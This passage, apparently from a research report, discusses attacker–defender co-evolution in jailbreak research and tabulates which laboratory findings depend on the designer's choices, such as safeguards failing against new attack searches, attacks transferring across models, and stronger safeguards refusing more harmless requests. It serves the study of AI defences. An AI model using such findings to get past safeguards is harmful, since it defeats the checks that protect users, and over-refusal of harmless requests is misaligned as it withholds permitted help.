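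Reciprocal redesign still counts as co-evolution under the three conditions, because each side changes in response to the other. But some laboratory results are less relevant to it. Disengagement, for example, may end sooner outside the laboratory, because a person who gets only refusals can read about or think of a new method. Attack searches that use a language model for mutation fall between random mutation and deliberate redesign, since the model can make sensible changes before selection.

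### Which findings depend on the designer

The table lists the findings roughly from least to most dependent on the designer's choices.

| Laboratory finding | Why it depends little or much on the designer |
| --- | --- |
| A safeguard does worse against a new search than against old attacks | Little: automated searches and human experts both found this, against many kinds of defence. It requires only that someone searches again. |
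| Attacks often work on several models | Little: people who chose their own attacks in public competitions found the same, though the amount of transfer varies widely. |
| Stronger safeguards tend to refuse more harmless requests | Fairly little: deployed products show the same tension, but the training data affect how severe it is. |
| A changing attacker trains a better defender than a frozen one | Considerably: the result varied with the judge, the training budget and the harmless prompts in the test. |
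| Attacks become less varied | Greatly: a reward for success alone favours repetition, and a designer can reward variety instead. |
| Contests cycle less and slow down | Greatly: in Core War, the designers kept old champions as fixed opponents and chose how many each new warrior had to face. |
| One side adapts faster | Greatly: the designer sets how many queries and updates each side gets. |
| A particular attack works best | Greatly: a different random seed in the model's initial training is often enough to change the winner. |
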